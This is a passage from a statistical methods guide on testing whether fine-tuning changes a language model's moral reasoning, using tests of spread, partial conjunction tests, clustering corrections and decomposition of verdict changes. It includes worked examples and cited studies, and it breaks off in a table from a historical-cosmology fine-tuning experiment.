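A mixed model estimates the average change and its variation across cases together, from the single answers. In Rouder and Haaf's version, adapted to language models, the score of one answer to case i is:

score = aᵢ + m × θᵢ + noise

The term m is 0 for the base model and 1 for the fine-tuned one, so aᵢ is the base model's true score on case i, and θᵢ is the true change in that score from fine-tuning. The analysis treats the θᵢ as random effects drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ.

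Many analyses mistakenly give each case its own starting level aᵢ but only one shared change. This assumes the uniform shift that the researcher wanted to test. It also overstates the precision of the average change, because it treats the 1,200 answers as the only source of uncertainty. In the example, the standard error of the average change would be about 1.2 points instead of 3.8.

Rouder and Haaf compare three versions of the statistical model, each matching a claim about fine-tuning. In the first, the effect is the same for everyone, which corresponds to a uniform shift. In the second, effects differ in size but all have the same sign. In the third, both size and sign can differ. The second usually matters most for a reasoning style, since a fine-tuned model could reason more from duty on every case, but by different amounts.

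They judge the versions by Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicted the data than another. One example uses the Stroop task, where people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink if the word names a different colour. In one dataset, nine of the 121 participants seemed to be faster when the colours differed. Even so, the Bayes factor was 6.4 to 1 in favour of a model in which everybody's true effect had the usual direction, because noise could account for the nine exceptions. The ratio depends partly on the size of effect the researcher expects beforehand, and was 4.7 to 1 with larger expected effects.

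Case 12 differs from those nine people because its change is six standard errors below zero. Noise is therefore not a plausible explanation, and the second version of the model fits the 12 cases very badly.

The best number of answers per case depends on the question. In the example, doubling the answers per case from 50 to 100 would reduce the standard error of the average change only from 3.84 to about 3.75, since most of the variation is between cases. Doubling the number of cases would reduce it to about 2.7. Miller's general rule is to add answers until the noise in each case's score is small compared with the real variation between cases. Averaging over answers can help much more in experiments where two models score similarly on most questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining averaging with pairing made it possible to detect differences several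 times smaller.

More answers also help establish the direction of change on individual cases. Rouder and Haaf suggest about 100 trials per person in each condition. In *Do Individual Effects Reflect Quantitative or Qualitative Differences in Cognition?*, Schubert, Hagemann and Göttmann (2021) recommend simulating the planned experiment instead of relying on a fixed number. This is good advice for language models too, because the noise in a duty score varies with the scoring method and the case. A pilot run on the base model can provide the noise estimate for the simulation.

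### How many new cases would move towards duty

If the true changes follow a normal distribution, the share of new cases that move towards duty is Φ(μ/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If we use the standard deviation of the raw changes as a rough substitute for τ, the share in the example is Φ(15/13.3), or 87 per cent. Without case 12, it is Φ(18.5/5.3), or over 99.9 per cent.

The raw standard deviation still contains sampling noise, but removing that noise only raises the first figure to about 88 per cent. The main problem is using the normal distribution, because a single case changes the expected share of exceptions from about 1 in 8 to fewer than 1 in 1,000.

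Neither figure is very reliable. A normal distribution with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 13.3 would put 35 per cent of changes below 10 points, or about four cases in 12, but only case 12 is below 10. The data look much more like a tight group with one exception than like a broad bell curve, and a normal distribution can't represent that pattern.

Medical researchers face the same problem. *Meta-analysis Using Flexible Random-effects Distribution Models* discusses 23 trials of spinal manipulation for back pain, in which most results lay close together and a few were much larger, and concludes that the usual normal model was unsuitable. *How likely is unmeasured confounding to explain meta-analysis-derived associations*, a study of HIV risk behaviours, used a normal model to estimate shares only when there were at least ten studies and the estimated share was between 15 and 85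 per cent. The 12 cases would be enough, but the estimated shares of 87 and 99.9 per cent are both outside that range.

A binomial interval uses only whether each case moves towards duty, so it needs no assumption about how the sizes of the changes are distributed. Eleven out of 12 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 62 to 99.8 per cent for the share of such cases that move towards duty. As with any inference about new cases, the 12 must be independent draws from a described population. If the researcher picked them because they seemed likely to respond to training on duty, the interval applies only to other cases picked the same way.

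It also describes measured changes, and noise can reverse the sign of a small change. This is a minor concern here because the two smallest rises are 2.75 standard errors above zero.

When every case moves the same way, there is a simple lower bound. If the true share is s, the probability that all n cases move towards duty is sⁿ. Any s that makes this smaller than 0.05 is implausible, so the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is 0.05^(1/n):

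| Cases, all moving towards duty | 10 | 12 | 20 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the share (%) | 74 | 78 | 86 | 90 | 95 | 99 |

Even if all ten cases move towards duty, a quarter of new cases could still fail to do so. To say that at least 95 per cent of new cases move towards duty, the researcher needs 59 cases without an exception.

This is also why dropping case 12 after seeing the results would be misleading. The one-sided lower bound would rise from 66 per cent (11 out of 12) to 76 per cent (11 out of 11). If the researcher thinks cases with very high base scores need separate treatment, they should say so in the plan, before collecting the answers.

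Exceptions deserve a sentence or two in the write-up. *When Average is Over* describes two psychology studies in which 4 of 25 and 3 of 24 participants showed the reverse of the usual effect. Neither paper discussed these exceptions, which would have been evidence against one of the leading theories if they were real. Similarly, a write-up that claims the model now reasons from duty in general should explain why it does so less than before about lying under oath.

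The share of cases that rise doesn't show how large the rises are, so it helps to set a second threshold. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent*, for instance, estimates both the percentage of positive effects and the percentage above 0.2 standard deviations. Sampling noise matters more for a threshold like this, because it spreads out the measured changes and can push cases to the wrong side.

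*Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses* describes a correction that pulls each change towards the average before counting. It multiplies the change's deviation from the average by √(τ²/(τ² + v)), where v is the noise variance. When case 12 is excluded, this factor is 0.66, and the correction increases the number of changes of at least 13 points from eight to all eleven. Across all 12 cases, 11 changes are positive both before and after the correction.

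### Testing whether at least u of n cases moved

The intervals above are about new cases. In 2008, Benjamini and Heller published a test that can be used to assess how many of these particular cases changed, after accounting for sampling noise. Dror and colleagues adapted it to comparisons between language-processing systems.

The test starts with a one-sided p-value for each case, because the researcher wants evidence of movement towards duty. With 50 answers per score, a rise of 11 points is 2.75 standard errors and has a p-value of 0.003. Larger rises have smaller p-values, and case 12, which moved away from duty, has a p-value of almost 1.

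To test whether at least u of the n cases moved towards duty, the researcher puts the p-values in order from smallest to largest. In the Bonferroni form, the combined p-value is:

(n − u + 1) × the u-th smallest p-value

For u = 11, that is 2 × 0.003, or 0.006. For u = 12, it is 1 × 1, or 1, so the test fails. The researcher starts at u = 1 and works upwards, stopping at the first value that fails. Here, all the values up to 11 pass, so the researcher can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 11 of the 12 cases moved towards duty.

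The other common form uses Fisher's method. It drops the u − 1 smallest p-values, adds up −2 ln p for the rest, and compares the total with a chi-square distribution with 2(n − u + 1) degrees of freedom. Fisher's method can combine several cases with moderate evidence, whereas the Bonferroni form relies on a single p-value. The difference is large if the researcher has drawn only 10 answers per score. Assuming the same measured changes, the standard error of each rises from 4 to 8.9 points:

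| Answers per score | Cases with p below 0.05 | "At least u" by Bonferroni | "At least u" by Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Fisher's method, unlike the Bonferroni form, needs independent p-values. If the researcher samples the answers to each case separately, the sampling errors are independent even when the cases concern similar subjects, so Fisher's method is suitable for a conclusion about these two models on these 12 cases. According to *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, other combining rules can be used if they are valid under the kind of dependence that exists among the p-values.

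Dror and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 comparisons with no real differences. Counting the p-values below 0.05 overstated the number of real differences in 96.3 per cent of the simulations. Fisher's form did so in 2.1 per cent and the Bonferroni form in 0.1 per cent. When some of the comparisons were correlated, the figure for Fisher's form rose to 23.4 per cent, above the intended limit of 5 per cent, while the Bonferroni form stayed within it at 4.6 per cent.

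One of their real examples shows why the direction has to be part of the test. They compared two systems for labelling parts of speech in 23 languages and, using Fisher's form, found a difference in at least 16. To identify individual languages, they also used the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on until one is too large. It identified six languages. The first system was more accurate in three of these (Hungarian, Chinese and Czech) and the second in the other three (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The figure of 16 therefore can't mean that the same system was better in 16 languages, even though they present the test as one of superiority.

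These tests give only a lower limit on the number of cases that changed. Heller (2012) explains in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* that, at the chosen confidence level, the true number lies between the largest u that passes and n. With 10 answers per score, the Bonferroni result of "at least 1" is compatible with all 12 cases having moved. It is weak evidence of a general change and no evidence that the change was limited to one case.

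Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, note that trying different values of u also gives a confidence interval for the proportion of real effects. They apply their version to the benefits of new anticoagulant drugs across groups of patients. For the 12 cases here, real effects in at least 11 mean a proportion of at least 92 per cent. This lower bound is much higher than the binomial interval's 62 per cent because it covers only the cases tested, while the binomial interval also allows for how different the next 12 might be.

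### When some cases are related

Now suppose the 12 cases are really four dilemmas in three versions each. Cases 1 to 3 are versions of the first dilemma, cases 4 to 6 of the second, and so on. Like rewordings of the bus-driver dilemma, the three versions of each dilemma aren't independent of one another.

A clustered standard error allows for versions of the same dilemma moving together. In Miller's formula, the researcher subtracts the overall average from each change, adds up the results within each dilemma, squares the four totals and adds the squares. Dividing the square root of that sum by the number of cases gives the standard error. When versions of a dilemma move together, their deviations have the same sign, so the totals are larger than they would be if the versions were unrelated and the deviations largely cancelled.

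Correcting for clustering can make standard errors much larger. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three tests of language models. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, 1.88 times as large on a maths test with each question translated into several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on another reading test.

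In the invented example, the formula raises the standard error of the average change from 3.8 to 4.5 points. That is still too small, because the formula needs many clusters to be accurate and there are only four. A safer approach is to average the changes within each dilemma and analyse the four averages, which are 21.3, 21.7, 17.3 and −0.3. The standard error of their mean is 5.2 points. A t-test on them gives t = 2.88 with 3 degrees of freedom and p = 0.06, compared with p = 0.002 when the 12 cases are treated as independent.

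The sign-flip test weakens even more, with its p-value rising from 0.007 to 0.25. There are only 16 ways to swap the labels on four dilemmas, and 4 of them give an average change at least as large as the observed one. Even if all four dilemmas had moved strongly towards duty, the p-value could not have fallen below 2/16, or 0.125.

With more dilemmas, a researcher can resample whole dilemmas at random and recalculate the average each time. Kaplan does this 10,000 times in the drift study, keeping all six wordings of a question together. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for such comparisons, in which two models answer the same questions and some of the answers are related.

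Clustering also affects the share of cases. Three of the four dilemmas moved towards duty on average, and the fourth hardly moved. This gives a 95 per cent binomial interval of about 19 to 99 per cent for the share of new dilemmas that would move towards duty, so the researcher couldn't conclude that most of them would.

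## Testing whether answers have become more alike

Comparing the spread of a model's answers to different cases before and after fine-tuning tests whether the answers have converged. Reduced spread can also seem to be a sign of a single reasoning style, because a model that reasoned in one way about everything might start to give similar answers to different cases. But a uniform shift, which moves every answer by the same amount, leaves the spread unchanged, so a clear fall in spread on any one scale is evidence against it.

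Following a rule doesn't always reduce spread either. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models to imagine being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and to judge their share. They compared the answers with those 150 people had given to the same questions in an earlier study. People judged 81 per cent of envy-free divisions fair (those where they would not prefer anyone else's share), and 39 to 48 per cent of divisions that met one of three looser standards. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 96 per cent of the envy-free divisions fair and at most 5 per cent of the looser ones. Han and colleagues conclude that models act as though they apply a fixed decision rule. If so, the rule made the model's answers more alike within each type of division but further apart between types. The standard deviation of the percentages across the five standards in the comparison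 is about 38 points for Gemini and 15 for people.

### How one case can decide the result

In the 12-case example from the previous section, the standard deviation of the duty scores fell from 15.3 points to 5.1. The F-test divides one variance by the other, which gives 234.7/26.2, or 8.97. If both sets of scores came from normal distributions with equal variance, a ratio at least this far from 1 would occur about 0.1% of the time (p ≈ 0.001).

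The Brown–Forsythe test replaces each score with its distance from its model's median, then compares the models' average distances. The average distance is 8.5 points for the base model and 4.2 for the fine-tuned one. The test statistic is 1.30 and the p-value is about 0.27, so there is no clear evidence of a change in spread from this test.

The disagreement comes from case 12, which scored 90 before training, 45 points above the base model's average. Squared in the F-test, that deviation is 2,025, or 78 per cent of the 2,582 total for all 12 cases. The test then calculates the p-value as if the scores were normally distributed, and normal distributions seldom produce a score that far from the rest. The large variance therefore looks like a reliable property of the base model.

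The Brown–Forsythe test uses each answer's absolute distance from the median, not the squared distance. Case 12 is 48 points from the median, and including it raises the base model's average distance to 8.5 points, from 4.9. It also raises the standard deviation of those distances to 12.9, from 3.5, which makes the average much less certain. The two models' averages differ by 4.3 points, with a standard error of 3.8. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives 1.14, and squaring that gives the test statistic, 1.30.

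Without case 12, the tests agree. The standard deviations are 6.1 and 5.0 points, the F-test gives F = 1.50 (p = 0.53), and the Brown–Forsythe test gives p = 0.51.

The F-test is unreliable for scores like these. Boos and Brownie (2004) explain in *Comparing Variances and Other Measures of Dispersion* that its false-positive rate depends on kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If the true kurtosis is 5, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level gives false positives about 12 per cent of the time, however many cases there are. The base scores here have a kurtosis of about 7.5, although 12 cases give only a rough estimate. Tests of averages are much less affected, because averages of many scores are close to normal even when the scores aren't.

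Boos and Brownie recommend Brown–Forsythe for general use, but the test can miss real differences in small samples, so the 0.27 in the example isn't conclusive. One extreme case moved to the middle, and there is little sign that the other eleven moved closer together. If the researcher adds more high-scoring cases to check whether such cases usually fall, they should choose the cases using one batch of base-model answers and score them using a fresh batch. Otherwise, regression to the mean will produce some of the fall.

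### Testing spread when both models answer the same cases

The F-test and the Brown–Forsythe test both assume that the two sets of scores are independent samples. Here, both sets come from the same cases, and their correlation is 0.54. With normal data, such a correlation makes the ratio of the variances vary less from sample to sample than it would if the sets were independent, so an F-test that ignores the pairing loses power.

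The Pitman–Morgan test uses the pairs. For each case, the researcher adds the two scores and also subtracts one from the other. The covariance of the sum and the difference is:

cov(x + y, x − y) = var x − cov(x, y) + cov(y, x) − var y = var x − var y

The two middle terms cancel, so the variances are equal exactly when the sum and the difference are uncorrelated. We can therefore use an ordinary correlation test to check whether the variances are equal.

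In the example, the covariance is 234.7 − 26.2, or 208.5, and the correlation r is 0.845. The test statistic is r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)), which is 4.99 on 10 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.0005. *Robust approach for comparing two dependent normal populations through Wald-type tests* (2022) describes this as the best unbiased test of equal variances for paired normal data. But it depends on case 12 as heavily as the F-test does. Without that case, the correlation falls to 0.24 and the p-value rises to 0.48.

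The rank version of the test limits the influence of a single case by replacing the ordinary correlation with Spearman's, which uses only the order of the sums and of the differences. Case 12 still has the largest sum and the largest difference, but how much larger they are no longer affects the result. The correlation is about 0.37 and the p-value about 0.23. R users can run this version with the function described on RDocumentation's *mcculloch.Var.test* page.

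Ranking helps but doesn't fully solve the problem of heavy tails. Wilcox (2015), in *Comparing the variances of two dependent variables*, simulated pairs of scores with equal variances and counted how often each test wrongly rejected equality at the 5 per cent level. He also measured power, the percentage of simulations in which a test found a real difference. The power figures are for 20 normally distributed pairs with one standard deviation twice the other, and the two scores in each pair are uncorrelated throughout:

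| Test | False positives, normal, 20 pairs (%) | False positives, heavy tails, 20 pairs (%) | False positives, heavy tails, 100 pairs (%) | Power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitman–Morgan | 5.1 | 25.6 | 35.5 | 84 |
| Rank version | 5.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 78 |
| HC4 version | 4.7 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 74 |

The Pitman–Morgan test performed worse with more data when the distributions had heavy tails. The usual test of correlation assumes that the differences are equally scattered at every value of the sum. With heavy tails, pairs with extreme sums tend to have widely scattered differences, so the test's standard error is too small.

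The HC4 version corrects that standard error. It fits a line predicting the difference from the sum, then allows the scatter to vary along the line and gives extra weight to the line's errors on cases with extreme sums. *The Morgan-Pitman Test of Equality of Variances* (Arratia, Cabaña and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps for comparing the errors of two machine-learning models on the same data. In the 12-case example, the correction raises the standard error of the slope from 0.12 to 2.05, and the t statistic falls from 4.99 to 0.29 (p-value about 0.77). Nearly all the information about the slope comes from case 12, so the slope estimate is very uncertain.

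Even when a robust test finds a real fall in spread, only part of the range may have changed. Wilcox gives the example of 328 older adults who completed a depression questionnaire before and after a programme to improve their health. The median score was 10 both times. The HC4 version gave a p-value of 0.013 for the difference in variance, and in a plot, very high scores seemed to have become rarer while the rest of the distribution had hardly changed. If duty scores changed in this way, we should conclude that training had moderated the extreme cases, not that the model now treated every case alike.

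### Rank and permutation tests after centring

The Fligner–Killeen test is one of several other tests of spread that don't assume a normal distribution. It ranks all 24 distances from the medians together, converts the ranks to the values expected from a normal distribution, and compares the two models' averages. Minitab's technical paper on comparing two variances describes a modified form of this test as notably robust but laborious to compute, though 12 cases require little computation.

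The Ansari–Bradley test ranks the scores themselves from both ends towards the middle, so the lowest and highest scores both get rank 1. The model whose scores are more spread out therefore tends to have the lower total rank. *Improved q-values for discrete uniform and homogeneous tests* (2020) explains that this avoids a problem with the older Siegel–Tukey test, which allows two ways of ranking the same data that can lead to different conclusions. The researcher first has to subtract each model's median from its scores so that the test measures only spread, because a rise in the average would otherwise affect the ranks.

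A permutation test can keep each case's two scores paired. The researcher subtracts each model's average from its scores, swaps the two centred scores in some of the cases, and recalculates the difference between the models' sums of squares. Of the 4,096 possible sets of swaps, 346 give a difference at least as large as the real one in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.08. Whichever model receives case 12's deviation of 45 points will have much more spread, so the p-value depends on whether that model also tends to have the larger deviations in the other eleven cases.

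Here are the results for the 12 cases:

| Test | Uses the pairs? | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | No | F = 8.97 | 0.001 |
| Brown–Forsythe | No | F = 1.30 | 0.27 |
| Fligner–Killeen | No | χ² = 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Ansari–Bradley | No | Rank totals 72 and 84 | 0.49 |
| Pitman–Morgan | Yes | t = 4.99 | 0.0005 |
| Pitman–Morgan, ranks | Yes | Correlation 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Pitman–Morgan, HC4 | Yes | t = 0.29 | 0.77 |
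| Permutation after centring | Yes | Difference in sums of squares | 0.08 |

As with the scoring method, the researcher has to choose one of these tests before seeing the data.

Centring makes the rank and permutation tests only approximately distribution-free. An exact permutation test requires the swapped data to be as probable as the original data when the null hypothesis is true. But centring subtracts each model's average from its scores, so each model's scores must add up to zero, and swapping scores between models usually breaks that condition.

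The error from estimating the average shrinks as the number of cases grows. Boos and Brownie cite a proof that permutation after centring is correct in large samples for many measures of spread. However, rank tests such as Ansari–Bradley can have the wrong false-positive rate even in large samples if the data are centred on estimated medians and the distributions are skewed.

Robust tests also lose some power when the data are normal. In Wilcox's simulations, the HC4 version detected a doubled standard deviation in 74 per cent of samples, compared with 84 per cent for Pitman–Morgan. When one standard deviation was 1.5 times the other, the figures were 33 and 39 per cent. The loss can be larger for rank tests. Boos and Brownie cite earlier calculations for small normal samples in which the efficiency of a normal-scores rank test, relative to the F-test, ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. At 0.64, the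 F-test needs 64 cases to match the rank test with 100.

That drawback is usually acceptable for scores with obvious outliers, but it means that we can conclude very little from a large p-value based on 12 cases. An interval for the ratio of the standard deviations shows the uncertainty better. One way to get it is to resample whole cases at random, with replacement, and recalculate the ratio each time. Case 12 would be missing from about 35 per cent of the resamples, and the ratio in those would typically be close to 1.2, compared with 3.0 in the full data. An interval that covers both values is appropriately wide.

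### Ceilings

A real fall in spread can still have a dull explanation, and limits on the scale are a common one. Suppose the base model says yes to three cases in 30, 50 and 70 per cent of its answers, and fine-tuning makes it equally more inclined to say yes to all three. The usual way to express this is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of yes answers:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Standard deviation |
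|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, share of yes | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Base, log-odds | −0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned, log-odds | 1.15 | 2.00 | 2.85 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned, share of yes | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

Every case rose by 2 log-odds, but the standard deviation of the shares fell by more than half (a variance ratio of about 4.5). With enough cases, any good test of spread would detect this change. The shares did become more alike, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model had stopped distinguishing between the cases.

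The human judgments in the treasure study show how much a difference in log-odds can shrink in percentage points near the ends of the probability scale. When people saw everyone's share but only their own valuations, the estimated probabilities of accepting proportional and envy-free divisions were 98.5 and 94.3 per cent, a gap of 4 points, or 1.36 log-odds. When they also saw how the other pirates valued their own shares and the participant's, the estimates were 80.5 per cent for proportional divisions and 60.7 per cent for one of the looser standards. That gap was larger in percentage points, at 20, but smaller in log-odds, at 0.98.

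Repeating the test on log-odds is therefore a useful check. If the spread falls in shares but not in log-odds, a ceiling can explain the result. The check fails when a model gives the same answer every time, because shares of 0 and 1 have no finite log-odds. For this reason, Han and colleagues could not estimate log-odds for many combinations of model and fairness standard.

This problem has little effect on the duty scores in the 12-case example. None of the fine-tuned scores is above 68, and the score for case 12 fell from near the ceiling.

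### Less variation between answers to the same case

If fine-tuning makes a model more likely to repeat its answer when given the same case again, its scores contain less sampling noise and look more alike, even if the true differences between cases haven't changed.

Suppose the true scores have a variance of 25 in both models, but single answers to one case have a standard deviation of 20 points in the base model and 10 in the fine-tuned one. With four answers per case, the expected variance of the measured scores falls from 25 + 400/4, or 125, to 25 + 100/4, or 50. With 50 answers per case, it falls only from 33 to 27. Drawing the same number of answers from both models doesn't remove the difference, because single answers are noisier in the base model.

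The remedy is to draw two separate batches of answers from each model and calculate the covariance between the two sets of case scores. This estimates the true variance between cases, because the noise in the two batches is independent. If the answers have become more alike, both this covariance and the ordinary variance should fall.

Whether fine-tuning makes a model more repetitive depends on the model and the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measured the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If a model answers yes 70 per cent of the time and no otherwise, this probability is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. At 95 per cent yes, it is about 0.91.

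Four small models were fine-tuned on answers from three large public opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models gave matching answers more often than the survey respondents did, by median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough training data, the ratios for all four models came close to 1. On programming problems, some models' answers varied too much before training and others' varied too little, and training moved both towards the human level.

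This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always make answers more uniform. It also suggests that if a model learned to imitate a single philosopher well, it would probably become more repetitive, because one philosopher's works vary much less than a national survey. The repetition could come from a narrower choice of phrases and examples, so it wouldn't show that the model treats different cases in the same way.

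### Collapse onto the commonest answer

A model's answers can also become more alike if it learns which answer is most common in its training data. Han and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on 1,190 human judgments about shares of treasure. They tested it on 310 judgments about scenarios that weren't in the training set.

Two groups of questions showed everyone's share and asked whether the participant's own was acceptable. On these, Phi-4's agreement with people rose from 27 to 80 per cent when only the participant's valuations were visible, and from 6 to 64 per cent when the question also gave information about the others' valuations. But the model had gone from mostly answering no to always answering yes, so it no longer distinguished fair divisions from unfair ones.

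Always answering yes would produce the same gain in accuracy. If 64 per cent of the human answers in a group are yes, a model that answers yes to every question will agree with people 64 per cent of the time. The starting figure of 6 per cent is harder to explain, because always answering no should have scored about 36. Either Phi-4's original answers were almost always the opposite of people's, or many of them were in a form that the scoring didn't count.

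These verdicts are poor evidence about reasoning style. The prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No", so the test recorded no reasons. Han and colleagues also trained the model only once. They always took its most likely answer, so a case with a 55 per cent chance of "Yes" and a case with a 99 per cent chance would both be recorded as "Yes". Sampling many answers, or measuring the probability of "Yes" directly, would show whether the model still treated the cases differently.

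A larger survey experiment suggests that measuring probabilities won't always restore the lost spread. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) asked models to answer World Values Survey questions as particular people from 12 countries. Fine-tuning Tulu 3 70B, an open model, on pairs of survey answers raised its accuracy from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent. But the standard deviation of its answers to the same question within a country fell from 64 to 50 per cent of the human figure. Sampling the fine-tuned model at a temperature of 1 instead of 0 changed only 3.7 per cent of its answers and raised the standard deviation to just 51 per cent of the human figure.

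This kind of collapse can raise a model's accuracy score. Always giving the most common answer for each country and question would have been correct 63.2 per cent of the time, more often than any model in the study, and would have had no spread. General training can also reduce spread. The Llama model that Tulu 3 is built on had a ratio of 1.22 before any instruction training and 0.59 after the first stage, which was unrelated to this survey. A researcher who finds reduced spread after training a model on philosophy therefore needs to compare it with the change in a model trained on neutral text.

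The test cases should include many where the rule gives the less common answer, to distinguish a model that applies the rule consistently from one that always gives the same answer. If a model trained on duty is supposed to respect valid promises, about half the cases should contain an invalid promise or none. A model that applies the rule will then change its verdict depending on the promise, while a model that has only learned to say "keep it" will say so in every case.

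### Comparing whole distributions

Instead of comparing averages or variances separately, a researcher can test whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Three common methods do this in different ways:

| Method | What the researcher calculates |
|---|---|
| Kernel test | Average similarity within each model's answers, added together, minus twice the average similarity between the models |
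| Energy-distance test | Twice the average distance between the models' answers, minus the average distance within each |
| Classifier test | How often a trained classifier correctly guesses which model wrote an answer it hasn't seen |

Kernel tests, energy-distance tests and classifiers can compare scores with several dimensions, such as a profile of moral considerations, or numerical representations of whole answers. A permutation test that swaps labels only within cases can provide the p-value for each method. With a suitable measure of similarity and enough data, kernel and energy-distance tests can detect any difference between two distributions, while a classifier can detect only differences it can learn.

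Broad tests such as the energy distance test can find changes that nobody thought to measure, but a positive result doesn't identify the kind of change. For example, a base model might score two cases 40 and 60. If fine-tuning raises both scores by 10, to 50 and 70, the average distance between the models' scores is 15 and the average distance within each model is 10, counting each score's distance from itself as zero. The energy distance is 2 × 15 − 10 − 10, or 10. If fine-tuning instead moves both scores to 50, the average distance between the models is 10 and the averages within them are 10 and 0, so the energy distance is again 10.

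Pooling the cases can also hide a change completely. If the scores for two cases go from 40 and 60 to 60 and 40, each has moved by 20 points, but the pooled scores are identical and the energy distance is zero. In the promise example, pooling makes the changed rule look like a uniform rise of 10 points, because two scores of 80 and two of 20 become two of 90 and two of 30. To catch such changes, the researcher has to compare the answers case by case or include the features of each case in the data.

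A distance from a target can also mislead because it can shrink while answers lose variety. Ziaei used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Fine-tuning Tulu 3 on the survey reduced the distance between its answers and people's from 0.69 to 0.55, even though the spread of its answers moved further from the human level. The answers had become better centred, which outweighed the loss of variety.

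Conversely, measures of variety can miss a change in which answers a model gives. Skobelev and colleagues prove that if a model's distribution is close enough to the target, two answers sampled from the model will match about as often as two sampled from the target. But similar rates of repetition don't imply similar distributions. A model that always says yes and one that always says no are equally repetitive but never give the same answer.

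When the three methods are applied to full answers, differences in register will probably dominate the results. A classifier could identify a model trained on sermons almost perfectly from words like "ought", so the researcher should first have another model rewrite the rationales in plain prose. Training the classifier on some subjects and testing it on others is also more informative. If a classifier trained on cases about promises still recognises the fine-tuned model in cases about hospital beds, something in the rationales recurs across subjects.

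## Finding out whether verdicts follow from the changed reasons

Fine-tuning may change both the reasons a model gives and the verdicts it reaches, but the new verdicts don't necessarily come from the new reasons. Tests that analyze verdict scores and rationale scores separately can't show whether they do.

### Splitting a change in verdicts

Suppose a set of cases asks a model to help someone tell a lie. A refusal here means the verdict "No, I won't help", not a failure to answer. The base model cites duty in 40 per cent of its answers and outcomes in the other 60 per cent. It refuses in 70 per cent of the answers that cite duty and 20 per cent of those that cite outcomes, which makes 40 per cent overall (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20). Two fine-tuned models both refuse 60 per cent of the time:

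| | Answers citing duty (%) | Refusals when citing duty (%) | Refusals when citing outcomes (%) | All refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Model B | 40 | 90 | 40 | 60 |

Model A cites duty twice as often as the base model, but for each kind of reason, it refuses as often as the base model does. Model B gives the same reasons as the base model in the same proportions, but refuses more often whichever reason it gives. Only Model A's results fit the claim that a new way of reasoning produced the new verdicts.

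Evelyn Kitagawa, an American demographer, published a formula in 1955 that separates the two kinds of change. Demographers use it to find out, for example, whether one town has a higher death rate because its people are older or because people of the same age die more often. Let pₖ be the share of answers that give rationale k and rₖ the refusal rate among those answers, with a prime for the fine-tuned model:

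change in refusals = Σ (p′ₖ − pₖ) × (rₖ + r′ₖ)/2 + Σ (r′ₖ − rₖ) × (pₖ + p′ₖ)/2

The first sum is the part of the change due to changes in how often each rationale appears. The second is the part due to different verdicts within each rationale. For Model A, the first sum is 0.4 × 70 − 0.4 × 20, or 20 points, and the second is zero. For Model B, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 20, also 20 points.

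Most real models will change in both ways. If a third model cited duty in 60 per cent of its answers, and refused in 90 per cent of those and 15 per cent of the rest, it would also refuse 60 per cent of the time. The formula attributes 12.5 points to the changed frequencies and 7.5 to the changed verdicts. Some analysts use the base model's rates and shares instead of the averages. That attributes 10 points to the frequencies and 5 to the verdicts, and leaves 5 that arise only because both changed at once. Averaging splits this remainder equally by convention.

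The mix of cases can also distort the result. If fine-tuning leads a model to cite duty in easy cases where it used to discuss outcomes, the overall refusal rate among its duty answers can change even if that rate stays the same within each case. It's therefore safer to apply the formula to each case, or each type of case, and then average the results.

### An experiment with historical cosmology

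*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) made a split of this kind for a model fine-tuned on old astronomy. The training texts were English translations of works from before Copernicus, including Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *De Caelo*. De Bernardis filtered out references to a moving Earth, many of them in translators' notes. He then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on the raw text with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the base model's weights in 4 bits each. He trained one version for 500 steps and another for 1,000.

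To test the models, he wrote 112 unfinished sentences in an old-fashioned style, many of them about the motions of the planets, and had each model continue every sentence five times. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the stance and frame of each model's 560 continuations. The stance, which corresponds to a verdict, was geocentric (the Earth is at the centre or doesn't move), heliocentric (the Earth moves) or ambiguous. The frame, which corresponds to a rationale, was premodern if the text explained things by celestial spheres, epicycles and similar machinery, and modern if it used orbits around the Sun.

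All the figures are percentages:

| | Base | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premodern frame | 30.9 | 64.5 | 65.4 |
| Geocentric | 8.2 | 14.6 | 15.9 |
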